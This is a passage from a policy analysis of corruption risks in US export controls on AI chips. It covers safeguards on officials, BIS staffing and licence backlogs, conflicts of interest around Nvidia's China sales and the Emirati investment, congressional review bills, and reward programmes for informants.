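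Officials who are stopped from one kind of corruption can switch to another. According to *Displacing corruption*, a study of a tariff cut, bribes for evading tariffs fell by 60% once there was less tariff to evade. But officials turned to extorting money from importers, and the average bribe per transaction rose by 70%. Similarly, if random checks stop a licensing official from selling approvals to smugglers, the official could still delay an honest exporter's licence and ask for money to release it.

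### Choosing and checking the official

Assigning officials randomly and late makes it hard for a smuggler to know whom to bribe. A computer should choose the licensing officer only after the exporter has applied, and an inspector should learn the address only on the day of the visit. If one of ten eligible officers is corrupt, a smuggler has a 10% chance of being assigned that officer. Withdrawing and refiling four times would raise the chance to 41%, so a refiled application must go back to the first officer.

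Using a computer to assign applications at random costs little. The larger drawback is lost expertise, because someone who reviews chips every day will usually understand a chip application better than a colleague who normally handles aircraft parts. Drawing only from qualified officers reduces this problem, but a small pool makes the draw easier to predict. Madagascar's experience shows that insiders may also manipulate the draw. BIS could make this harder by basing the draw on a random number published after the deadline and letting an outside auditor recompute every result.

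Rotation moves officials to new posts before they form corrupt relationships. The agency has to pay moving expenses and loses local knowledge, which matters most abroad, where an officer may need a year to learn who owns which warehouse. A departing officer can also introduce the smuggler to a successor, and a superior can use transfers to punish honest staff. Prohibition agents turned over constantly, yet their service remained corrupt. They were leaving the service altogether, so they had little to lose. Rotation works better when officials move between posts within a long career.

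If a license needs two independent sign-offs, a smuggler needs two corrupt officials instead of one. If 5% of officials are corrupt and both are chosen at random, the probability that both are corrupt is 1 in 400. If the first official can choose the second, that probability may be close to 1 in 20. The second official may also sign without reading, assuming the first was careful, so each should write down a decision before seeing the other's.

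If BIS gave each of its roughly 38,000 annual applications a second review lasting two hours, it would need about 40 more officials. It would need far fewer if it limited the second review to large orders of advanced chips. But a second reviewer would also have the power to hold up an honest exporter, so BIS would need a deadline after which the application goes to someone else.

Better pay is cheap for a small group. Giving 65 officers abroad an extra $20,000 each would cost $1.3 million a year, which is less than the price gap on one B300 server in December 2026. That gap also means pay alone can't match the largest bribes. A pension that officials lose if convicted of corruption helps deter those close to retirement, who have little future salary to lose. If one would lose $20,000 in pay and a pension worth $1 million, the honesty condition holds for bribes up to $1.02 million when the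 chance of detection is 0.5, but only up to $113,000 when it is 0.1. Taking away the pension also punishes the official's family, and courts may hesitate to do so for a small offence.

Asset declarations can reveal money that an honest salary doesn't explain. If an inspector who earns $120,000 a year buys a $380,000 house without a loan, investigators have reason to ask where the money came from. Collecting the forms is easy, but checking them takes investigators and access to bank records, and unverified forms mostly burden honest people. A careful official can also put a bribe in a cousin's name or accept a promise of a well-paid job later. The forms are still useful because proving that a declaration was false is often easier than proving what the official did in return for the money.

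The measure most worth paying for is a separate body that repeats some inspections. BIS carried out 1,786 checks after shipment in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Repeating a tenth of them at an assumed $10,000 each would cost about $1.8 million, or less than 1% of BIS's budget. An official who had approved twenty empty warehouses would have an 88% chance of facing at least one repeat visit. Catching the official this way assumes that the second team arrives before anyone can move servers in or out, and that the official can't find out which visits the team will repeat.

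The second team should report to someone other than the head of BIS. Otherwise, one superior could suppress both teams' findings. But separate agencies often cooperate badly. The customs service and the Coast Guard, for example, distrusted the new Prohibition agents even though all three answered to the same Treasury official. The second team therefore needs a legal right to BIS's records, because BIS may not share them willingly.

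### What BIS has to work with

BIS has grown but is still small for its task. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS's funded posts rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. Much of the recent money went to controls on Russia and a new office for the security of communications technology, so not all of it helped with chips.

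The shortage is most obvious abroad. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told lawmakers in June 2025 that the agency had 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30 (Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025)). Officers posted abroad did about 88% of the 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025. With 12 officers, that is about 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days, across 73 countries and all kinds of controlled goods. Assigning officers to checks at random does little in a country that has one officer or none.

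The $450 million requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027 is almost twice the previous year's budget. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that this would pay for 290 new agents and raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* provides a smaller increase, to $414.2 million. With 65 officers, BIS could form five regional pools of 13 and draw inspectors at random from each.

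Justifying BIS's enforcement budget by the fines it brings in could distort which cases agents pursue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents bring in three to ten times their cost in fines each year. BIS imposed more than $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, but $252.5 million of that came from the Applied Materials settlement. An agency that must pay for itself has a reason to pursue rich companies with good records rather than smugglers whose money is abroad. The Wickersham Commission noticed a similar problem among Prohibition agents, who were more interested in making many arrests than in preparing important cases.

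BIS also lacks the capacity to process license applications promptly. In fiscal 2023, it received 37,943 applications, denied 2%, and took an average of 38 days on each. By August 2025, the backlog was the longest in more than three decades, a US official told Reuters (Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025)). A year later, some exporters to China had waited more than 12 months, although BIS's policies set a normal limit of 90 days, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026).

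One current and two former employees told NPR that Kessler was personally screening every application because of a fear of making wrong decisions. At the 2023 volume, he would have to screen about 150 each working day, or one every three minutes or so if he worked eight hours and had no other duties. A second review that fast can't catch a well-prepared lie, and applications pile up whenever he is busy with something else.

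The department has defended slower licensing. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, testified that licences used to be "rubber-stamped", even for sensitive technology. The 2% denial rate is consistent with his claim but doesn't prove it, because exporters seldom file applications they expect to fail. More scrutiny is reasonable for advanced chips but harder to justify for every product. Kessler could leave routine cases to career staff and examine a random sample of their decisions.

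BIS has also lost people who could do this work. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled staff had left in 18 months, including its main chip expert, and three senior posts were vacant in November 2026 (CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*). Fifty people would be almost 9% of the posts GAO counted for 2024. Eileen Albanese, a veteran whom the department let go, now works at the law firm Akin Gump. Such a move is legal and isn't evidence of bias in her earlier decisions, but officials who hope for a job with exporters or their lawyers have a reason not to offend them. Barring former officials from working for recent license applicants would reduce the temptation, but it would also deter some of the engineers BIS most needs.

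A public finding of misconduct deters officials from taking bribes much more than a quiet resignation does, because it makes it harder for them to move to a well-paid outside job. A law firm, for example, is unlikely to hire someone who has just lost a government job for taking bribes. Officials who expect to be able to resign quietly have less reason to stay honest, since they could still earn more elsewhere.

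### Telling overload from corruption

Slow licences and abandoned investigations can be signs of bribery, or of an overloaded or badly managed office. The prosecutions and official statements described so far don't establish that any licensing or customs official took a bribe over AI chips. In a statement on Megaspeed, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department counted 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations and mentioned no bribed official.

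Some unnamed current and former officials told CBS News that Lutnick and Kessler had obstructed dozens of investigations into suspected chip diversion, and that frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI (CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). They did not allege that either was paid to do so. Lutnick's spokesman called any claim that Lutnick interfered "completely false". If the officials' account is right, the FBI gave investigators a way around superiors who were blocking their cases, much as a separate inspection body would.

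BIS could use the method from Madagascar to check its own records for signs of bribery. If delays come from overload, similar applications should take about as long whoever files them. Suppose chip licences normally take 300 days, but one law firm's applications take 60 when a particular officer handles them and 300 when anyone else does. That would justify an investigation, especially if the fast applications also involved riskier buyers. BIS's analysts would have to compare officers who handle the same technology, because licensing staff specialise and some products are simpler to review. They would also have to exclude cases that superiors had openly ordered staff to speed up.

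Backlogs and corruption can make each other worse. When staff are rushing through a year's backlog, a corrupt official can pass off a bought approval as a hurried mistake, whereas an unexplained approval stands out in an office that decides most applications within 40 days and records its reasons. The backlog also gives the official a new way to collect bribes, because an exporter losing millions of dollars while waiting might pay just to have its file opened.

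## Handling conflicts of interest among those who set the rules

A president, a cabinet member or a legislature with a financial interest in chip sales can change the rule instead of breaking it. The chips then reach the same buyer under a valid licence, and even a full inspection finds no violation. By contrast, an inspector who sells a favourable report breaks a rule, and a second inspector may find out.

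The honesty condition is little help here because the sum an official must stand to lose grows without limit as the chance of detection and punishment approaches zero, so no salary or fine is large enough. Often there is also no bribe. A rule-maker may legally own shares in a company that gains from the change, or have relatives who do business with the buyer. A safeguard therefore has to work before the decision, by removing the private interest or by requiring the agreement of someone who doesn't share it.

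For an exporter, loosening a rule can be safer than evading it. On a call in January 2026, Nvidia's Tim Teter told more than a dozen officials working on the H200 licence terms that he had been in a meeting about them with President Trump and Jensen Huang. "He wants this to go fast," Teter said, according to Semafor's account in Freedom Bunker. Lobbying is legal, and BIS says four departments sign off on the final terms. But under the vetting threshold Nvidia wanted, a front company could have bought several thousand chips without vetting, and the seller would not have broken any rule.

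### The government's share of chip sales to China

Since August 2025, the US government has asked for a share of Nvidia's permitted sales to China. The H20 in the table is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy earlier limits.

| Date | Chips | Share | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | H20 | 15% of revenue | An agreement with no regulation behind it |
| December 2025 | H200 | 25% | An announcement by Trump |
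| Since January 2026 | H200, AMD's MI325X | 25% | An import tariff |

Nvidia could ignore the first arrangement. That August, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company already had its licences and didn't have to pay until it saw "a true regulatory document", according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Can’t Pay US 15% Unless Trump’s Plan Formalised, Says CFO*.

Representative Gregory Meeks says Huang told lawmakers that he bargained Trump down from an initial request for 50% of H200 sales to 25%. Nobody has independently confirmed this account, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's China Chip Deal With NVIDIA Faces Scrutiny Over $25 Million Donation*. Meeks also says Teter warned Nvidia that it had no legal way to simply hand over its profits (Asianet Newsable, *Meeks Claims Trump Negotiated Nvidia Chip Sales to China Scandal*).

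The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for export licence applications. The administration got around both by taxing the chips when they enter the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and those bound for China must pass through the United States for independent testing. Jacobs explains in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* that the importer pays the 25% at that point, under a 1962 law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. A $1 million shipment of H200s bound for China therefore incurs a $250,000 tariff, while chips for American data centres are exempt.

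Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, calls the separation of the tariff from the licence "formal, not functional", because the tariff is still the price of using the licence. According to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, an import tariff is unlikely to face the same legal scrutiny as a cut of sales. Dong's argument seems stronger on what the tariff does, but a court might look mainly at its form. Dong expects that rival chipmakers, cloud companies and American customers with delayed orders could sue. Nvidia has little reason to sue, since it earns more with the tariff than with a ban. It told the press that the arrangement "strikes a thoughtful balance".

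So far the sums are small. In July 2026 BIS's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first limited deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August under Chinese import licences. The US allowed each company a quota, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and has since stopped. If the tariff was charged on the full price of all those chips, the treasury received $600 million.

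At an assumed $30,000 each, the roughly 879,000 chips that Commerce had approved by May would bring the federal government $6.6 billion. The government collects more than $5 trillion a year, so this would be little more than 0.1% of its revenue, and no official can keep the money. The income is a weak motive compared with a bribe, though a politician can cite it when defending a sale.

The tariff also gives the treasury a reason to pursue smugglers, since they don't pay it. The danger is in licensing decisions, because the government collects nothing when it refuses a licence, and it collects as much from a sale to a doubtful buyer as from a sale to a safe one. Meeks says Teter was not aware of any checks by Nvidia on the H200s after they were shipped to China. The government keeps its 25% even if those chips have since moved to a forbidden user.

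### The Emirati investment and the chip agreements

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that members of the Trump family founded with Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan agreed to buy 49% of it for $500 million. *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company* (Jaramillo, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the deal, which is based on sources and company documents. The president's son Eric signed the agreement. From an initial payment, $187 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to Witkoff family entities. Two senior officers of Tahnoon's companies joined World Liberty's board.

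Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42, an Emirati AI company that wanted American chips, and chairs MGX, an investment firm. In May 2025, MGX said it would use a World Liberty token to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Shortly afterwards, the Trump administration announced an agreement to supply the UAE with advanced chips, which the Biden administration had refused to do for fear that the chips would end up in China, according to ABC News' *White House faces questions over UAE royal’s investment*. The agreement reportedly covers up to 500,000 chips a year, with about 100,000 for G42, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

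World Liberty confirms the investment, but its spokesman says that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved and calls any claim of a link to the chip decisions "100% false". The White House says there is no conflict of interest because Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage. The White House counsel says that Witkoff has divested from World Liberty and takes no part in official matters that could affect his finances. In November 2026 Trump defended keeping his own ownership stake, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026).

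Critics infer from the sequence that the money influenced the decision. The price is limited evidence of this. Paying $500 million for 49% values the whole company at about $1 billion. If that valuation was fair, the Emirati buyers got what they paid for, but if the stake was worth only $100 million, the other $400 million would look much more like payment for something else. ABC News puts the family's later windfall from trading in World Liberty's token at roughly $5 billion, so the stake may have been cheap. Even at a fair price, the investment could still have been a favour if few others would have invested.

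The token deal probably brought in money too. The issuer of a dollar-backed token normally invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At an assumed 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the holder keeps the tokens.

The strongest reason to doubt the inference is that the administration dropped the Biden-era limits for a wide range of countries in the same month, so the UAE would probably have got more chips anyway. Better evidence would be special treatment, such as G42 getting easier terms than a similar company in a country that had invested nothing. Investigators could start with the preapproved entities that the November 2026 rule exempts from the UAE licence requirement, and ask who proposed each one and who objected.

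### Shares, a donation and the return of Nvidia's chief executive

At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, senators asked Huang about the president's investment in Nvidia. Trump held between $13 million and $62 million of Nvidia stock at the end of August, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in Truthout's *Huang Claims He Wasn't Aware Trump Had Tens of Millions Invested*. The White House says he does not manage his investments. Huang said he had not known of the holdings, and answered "Absolutely not" when Senator Jack Reed asked if he and Trump had ever discussed the president's profiting from Nvidia (Republic World's *Jensen Huang Denies Trump Helped His Return as Nvidia CEO*).

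Nvidia committed its $25 million for the White House ballroom in October 2025 and asked to remain anonymous. Huang told House members that the White House had requested the money, IBTimes UK reports. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The donation is about 1% of what Nvidia later earned from licensed sales to China in a single quarter, so a company could easily afford to pay that much for a licence. But Meeks has offered no evidence that the licences depended on the donation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*. Huang told senators that the gift was for "the United States' ballroom", not the president's. He also said he believed Nvidia had given $1 million to the inaugural fund, but denied paying $1 million for a dinner at Mar-a-Lago (Scripps News'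 *You sold out your country*).

The administration's part in Huang's return is better documented. He resigned on 12 November, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. It reversed its position by 23 November after Trump and Vice-President JD Vance pressed the directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Huang testified that he spoke to Trump twice during this period and that Trump sought nothing in return. He said Vance had offered the board the administration's assurances that Huang's return would not pose a national security risk, Business Today reports.

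Trump had a public reason to intervene. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value after the resignation, and he said he did not want to preside over a financial collapse. Still, the Justice Department was investigating Megaspeed while the White House was vouching for the head of Nvidia, which had sold to Megaspeed. An investigator might hesitate to reach a conclusion that embarrassed the president. Trump later said that "nobody has assurances" that Nvidia had not broken the law.

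The committee also authorised, by voice vote, a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department enforces the export controls. It will be used only if he fails to appear on 17 December. Lutnick had already agreed to a public hearing, writing "I have nothing to hide" (CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*). His sons now run Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to run. House Democrats are investigating whether the firm's business interests, and Nvidia holdings associated with his family, affected his decisions, but they have not established any wrongdoing (NDTV Profit's *Trump Aide Lutnick Skips Public Hearing, Agrees To Testify Under Oath*).

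### The policy case for allowing sales

Many people without a stake in Nvidia or World Liberty also want looser controls. They argue that foreign sales pay for research and support specialised suppliers, and that a customer who builds on Chinese chips will also adopt Chinese software and be hard to win back. The former congressman in Townhall makes both points. Huang made a similar case to Republican senators in December 2025, though Senator John Kennedy doubted that he could give objective advice (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). Congress shouldn't have to rely on the word of someone with a stake in the decision, even though he may be right.

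The research argument is currently weak for Nvidia, which has told investors to expect no revenue from China. It is stronger for ASML, which expects about 20% of this year's revenue from China, Eastland reports. The argument about keeping customers depends on whether China would build fewer chips of its own if it could buy American ones. Beijing's delays to H200 imports suggest it might not, but Chinese companies would probably buy more American chips if their government let them.

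The 25% tariff doesn't fit either side of this debate very well. If the aim is to fund American research, taking a quarter of the money works against it. If an H200 is too dangerous to sell to a Chinese laboratory, the tariff doesn't make it safer. The administration can answer that the sale is safe enough under the licence conditions and that the public should share in the gain. That position is coherent, and someone could hold it honestly.

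So a relaxed rule is only weak evidence of corruption. Suppose an observer initially sees a 10% chance that a company has bought a decision. The rule is certain to change if the company has bought it, and has a 50% chance of changing for ordinary policy reasons otherwise. Once the rule changes, the observer should raise that 10% estimate to about 18%. The statistical method from Madagascar's customs service can't help the observer much, because it compares many similar declarations and there are very few decisions like the one on the H200.

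### Removing the private interest

Divestment, in which an official sells the conflicting asset, is the cleanest remedy. An official can sell $62 million of Nvidia shares within a day. A stake in a private company takes longer to sell, and the sale can itself create a conflict, since the most eager buyer may be a foreign government. An independent valuer should therefore set a minimum and maximum price, and an ethics office should approve the buyer. A trust managed by the official's children doesn't remove the conflict if the official knows what it holds and still benefits when it gains value.

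American conflict-of-interest law exempts the president and vice-president. It applies to Lutnick and counts the holdings of a spouse or minor child, but not those of adult children. Congress could extend the law to cover the president, the vice-president and officials' adult children. The objection is that forcing adult children with their own careers to sell a family firm because their father took a government job would be harsh. A milder rule would require adult children to disclose their holdings and the official to recuse himself from decisions that affect those holdings.

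Recusal means the official keeps the asset but leaves the decision to someone else. It can work for an envoy such as Witkoff, because the administration can send another negotiator. It is weaker for a cabinet secretary, because the deputy who decides still reports to the secretary and knows what the secretary owns. It hardly works for a president, who can dismiss anyone making the decision in his place. Outsiders must also be able to verify the recusal from meeting records and messages. Huang has acknowledged regularly deleting messages, including some with Trump, according to Meeks, and has promised to keep them from now on.

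Regulators have used a third approach with World Liberty's new bank. They made Tahnoon's investment vehicle sign a rare agreement not to interfere in the bank's management, according to Minval Politika's *Шейх из Абу-Даби вложился в криптобанк семьи Трампа*, a Russian-language summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The agreement limits the investor's influence over the bank but doesn't address the risk that a president might favour the investor.

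Waiting periods deal with rewards that come after an official leaves government. American law bars senior officials from lobbying their former department for a year or more, but they can take a job with an exporter immediately. Congress could forbid the job itself for two years. To someone who discounts future money by 10% a year, a $1 million job is still worth about $810,000 after the wait, so the delay alone won't deter many people. The ban helps more because an unwritten promise of a job is hard to enforce two years later. It would also discourage engineers from joining the government, unless the state paid them during the wait. None of the three matters above depends on a future job, so a waiting period would not have changed any of them.

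### Making others agree to the change

Publishing each licence, with the buyer, the quantity and the reasons, would at least let outsiders criticise the decision. Lau and colleagues report that the approval records a House committee released in November 2026 include 75,000 chips for Alibaba as well as Tencent's share, and that both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The records ran only to May, so the public learned of these approvals at least six months late. Exporters would object that rivals could learn who their customers are. BIS could leave out prices and publish after 60 days, but the buyer's identity is too important to withhold for large shipments to China. BIS should also publish each request to change a draft rule and name whoever made it. Publication works best when someone also has the power to stop the sale, because a false reason can still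 sound convincing.

US Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would let Congress block licences to export advanced chips to China, Russia and four other countries. At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would have to send two committees the application, the conditions and its analysis of the risks. Congress could then block the licence by enacting a joint resolution. The same procedure has applied to arms sales since 1976, according to FDD Action (2026).

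A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. With every member voting, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. The Democrats will have at least 259 representatives and 56 senators in the new Congress, so they would need dozens of Republicans. The president can also hold a resolution for ten days, not counting Sundays, before he vetoes it, which leaves Congress less than three weeks of the 30 days to pass the resolution and override the veto.

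The review would also not cover the Emirati agreements, because the UAE is not among the six countries. Congress could fix this by adding to the list any country whose government, or a senior member of it, has invested in an official's family business.

The activist Laura Loomer objected that a later Democratic House could use the bill to approve sales to China. Representative Brian Mast, its sponsor, dismissed such criticism as "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points", according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). A better answer would have been that the procedure only lets Congress block a sale that the administration already wants to approve.

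A stronger design would forbid each sale until Congress approves it. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced such a bill in August 2025, with exceptions for humanitarian uses and American embassies, according to Congress.wiki. A president who favoured a sale would then need a majority in both houses, whereas under the AI OVERWATCH Act he needs only a third of one house to sustain his veto. But Commerce has approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them, and if each company needed its own act of Congress, even harmless sales could wait for years. Congress could require its approval only for the most powerful chips and leave older ones to BIS.

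The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in the defence bill would partly do this by banning sales of the most advanced chips outright. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call it permanent. Either way, a president could not lift it alone while it is in force.

Lawmakers have conflicts of interest too. Senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his earlier bill, which would have given American companies priority in buying AI chips. The White House backed the lobbying, and Congress dropped the bill from the previous year's defence package. A company may need to persuade only one of Congress's 535 members, which is easier than buying a majority. This year's chip measures, for example, could not enter the final package until Tim Scott, a committee chair, approved them. Any limits on officials' shareholdings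 should therefore apply to members of Congress, and a committee chair who blocks a chip bill should have to do so in a recorded vote.

An agreement among several countries would make it harder still for one government to relax the rules. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each control something that advanced chips require. They could agree that any relaxation needs the consent of all five, so a company that had won over Washington would still have to persuade four other governments. But the five would face the same temptation as CoCom's members, who kept approving exceptions for their own exporters. Taiwan earns money from manufacturing Nvidia's chips, South Korea earns money from supplying their memory, and the Netherlands wants ASML to sell more machines.

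The Match Act, another measure in the defence bill, would compel American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, the Korea Times reports. According to Eastland, American officials would negotiate with the allies first and then impose the controls on foreign companies anyway. That would stop an ally from relaxing the rules alone, but leave Washington free to do so. The United States is unlikely to give other countries a veto over its export licences, and a president could probably withdraw from an agreement that did. Under a more realistic arrangement, Washington would give the other four governments 60 days' notice of any relaxation and explain its reasons. They could not stop the change, but they could object publicly before the first chips shipped, and Taiwan could refuse to let those chips leave its factories.

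## Rewarding informants and setting penalties

Smugglers try to hide evidence from inspectors and auditors, but their colleagues may already have seen it. A government can pay these colleagues to report it, or promise leniency to those who took part in the smuggling. Both offers depend on penalties, because fines fund the payments and the threat of prison gives participants a reason to seek leniency.

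### What colleagues know and why they stay silent

The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* shows how much partners can know about each other. Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly used Thai companies as the nominal buyers of servers bound for China. In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million and certified that none would go to China. In a group chat called "GPU Partnership", Zheng discussed what the chips were worth in China and English mentioned documents he had faked. When Kelly drafted a message to recruit more partners, Zheng told him to delete every mention of China, and Kelly replied that he had already told other people.

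Anyone in the chat could have reported this, as could the people Kelly had told, but a warehouse inspector couldn't have seen any of it. The order fell through after the chip designer failed to verify the Thai end user. These are allegations from criminal complaints filed in March 2026.

Colleagues have good reasons to keep quiet. A shipping clerk who reports her employer may lose her job and struggle to find another in a small industry. She may have signed one of the false forms herself. An internal report may go to the people who arranged the evasion. She loses nothing by staying silent, and she may doubt that the government would act on a tip.

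Some people come forward regardless. An anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three men in a case involving $390 million of AI servers, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

### Three American award programmes

IAPS wants Congress to create a reward programme for export controls, modelled on the one run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The SEC pays informants 10–30% of what it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. IAPS credits the programme with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade, though nobody knows how many of these cases the SEC would have found without paying. IAPS also reports that tips have come from more than 130 countries. It cites research suggesting that the programme reduced accounting fraud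 and insider trading, but calls the subject understudied.

The Treasury's programme covers money laundering and sanctions. Its financial crime bureau, FinCEN, opened a portal for tips in February 2026 and then proposed to pay awards from a $300 million fund, according to McGuireWoods' *300 million reasons to talk* (2026). The awards would generally be 10–30% of penalties above $1 million, as in the SEC's programme. FinCEN would presume an award of the full 30% in cases worth $15 million or less, according to FindKnowDo's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program for AML and Sanctions Violations*.

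However, the Treasury may not pay informants who report chip export violations. Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program to Encourage Tips on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) notes that the proposal excludes violations of the Commerce Department's export controls, and that FinCEN will pay awards only after it issues a final rule. FinCEN could pass a tip on to BIS, according to Mayer Brown (2026), but BIS has no award programme of its own.

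The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create one. Its main terms are:

- an informant can receive 10–30% of the fine that BIS collects, with no minimum size of fine;
- BIS has 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if it is, to open an investigation;
- foreigners qualify, and informants can report anonymously, though BIS may require a name before it pays;
- an employee who proves retaliation gets the job back, double the lost pay and legal costs;
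- federal employees acting within their duties can't claim awards, and neither can anyone on the Entity List or two other government blacklists.

The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026. A House committee had approved a version by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. But Eastland did not list the bill among the three chip measures cleared for December's defence package, so it probably still needs its own vote in the House.

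The bill treats compliance staff and internal auditors less generously, although they are well placed to notice a suspicious order. They generally qualify for a reward only if they report the matter inside the company and then wait 120 days. In the Super Micro case, $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China in about three weeks, much less time than that. The bill waives the wait if the informant reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation, or that reporting is necessary to stop "significant financial harm". The second exception fits smuggling badly, because a diversion can enrich everyone involved and harm only national security. Congress could extend the exception to cover harm to national security.

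### An award on a $100 million diversion

Diversions of this size appear to happen. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says that the office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the bill, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each.

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction, so the maximum fine on a $100 million diversion is $200 million. If BIS collects all of it, the informant's award would be $20–60 million, which is at least 400 years' pay for a clerk who earns $50,000 a year.

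But she can't count on getting the award. If one tip in five leads to a fine that BIS collects, and the award takes four years to arrive, the $20 million is worth about $2.7 million on average to someone who discounts future money by 10% a year.

At the 50% premium of July 2025, the price gap on $100 million of servers is $50 million, so the smuggler could easily pay one clerk $3 million to stay silent. If ten colleagues know, he has to match the award each could get by reporting him, which would cost about $27 million, or more than half the gap. Awards are therefore most effective against schemes that need many people.

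Awards are much less effective against a front company with few assets. If BIS can collect only $2 million, the minimum award is $200,000, which is worth about $27,000 on the same assumptions, less than a $50,000 bribe. The bill also appears to calculate awards only from fines, so an informant whose tip lets agents seize 300 servers may get nothing if nobody pays a fine. Congress could fix this by adding an award of, for instance, 5% of the value of seized goods. For 300 servers at $281,000 each, that would be about $4.2 million.

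Most awards would be far below $60 million. IAPS puts median annual export penalties since fiscal 2011 at $29 million. If tips had led to all the penalties in such a year, informants would have shared $2.9–8.7 million. The Justice Department's new programme for fraud tips is less generous, with expected awards of $10,000–30,000 under its rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump, Vance Offer Americans Potential Cash Rewards for Reporting Fraud*. An award of that size may reassure someone who already wants to report, but it can't compete with a large bribe.

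### False reports and informants who wait

Large awards could tempt people to lie. Under the Senate bill, an informant must submit information under penalty of perjury to receive an award, and BIS may bar anyone who files several reports it judges not credible. An honest company can still lose customers if a false accusation leaks, so BIS should keep the company's name confidential, as well as the informant's, while it investigates.

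IAPS thinks people are highly unlikely to stage violations for the award, since the money comes only from penalties on the wrongdoer. This is persuasive for a smuggler who owns the business, because the fine would exceed the award, but less so for an employee who arranges an illegal sale and then reports the employer, who would pay the fine. The Senate bill would require BIS to base the size of an award on accuracy, relevance, timeliness and usefulness. The bill should also include the informant's own part in the violation, which FinCEN's proposal would take into account.

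An honest colleague may also wait for the fine to grow. Suppose a company diverts $10 million of servers a month. The maximum fine is $20 million after one month and $200 million after ten. If the award is 10–30% of that fine, an informant who reports after one month would get at most $6 million, while one who waits ten months would get at least $20 million. BIS can't remove the incentive to wait by adjusting awards within that range, unless it refuses to pay the late informant.

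Competition between informants encourages early reporting, because information must be new to BIS to earn an award. If ten colleagues each have a 5% chance of reporting in any month, someone who waits nine months has only about a 1% chance of still being first. When only one person knows, there is no competition, so BIS should calculate the award from what the company had diverted by the time that person had good evidence.

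### Leniency for the first to confess

An award may persuade a bystander to report smuggling, but someone who took part also risks prison. A leniency programme offers immunity or a lighter sentence to the first conspirator who confesses and gives evidence against the others. Competition authorities have long used such programmes against price-fixing cartels, whose members, like smugglers, have no reason to complain about each other.

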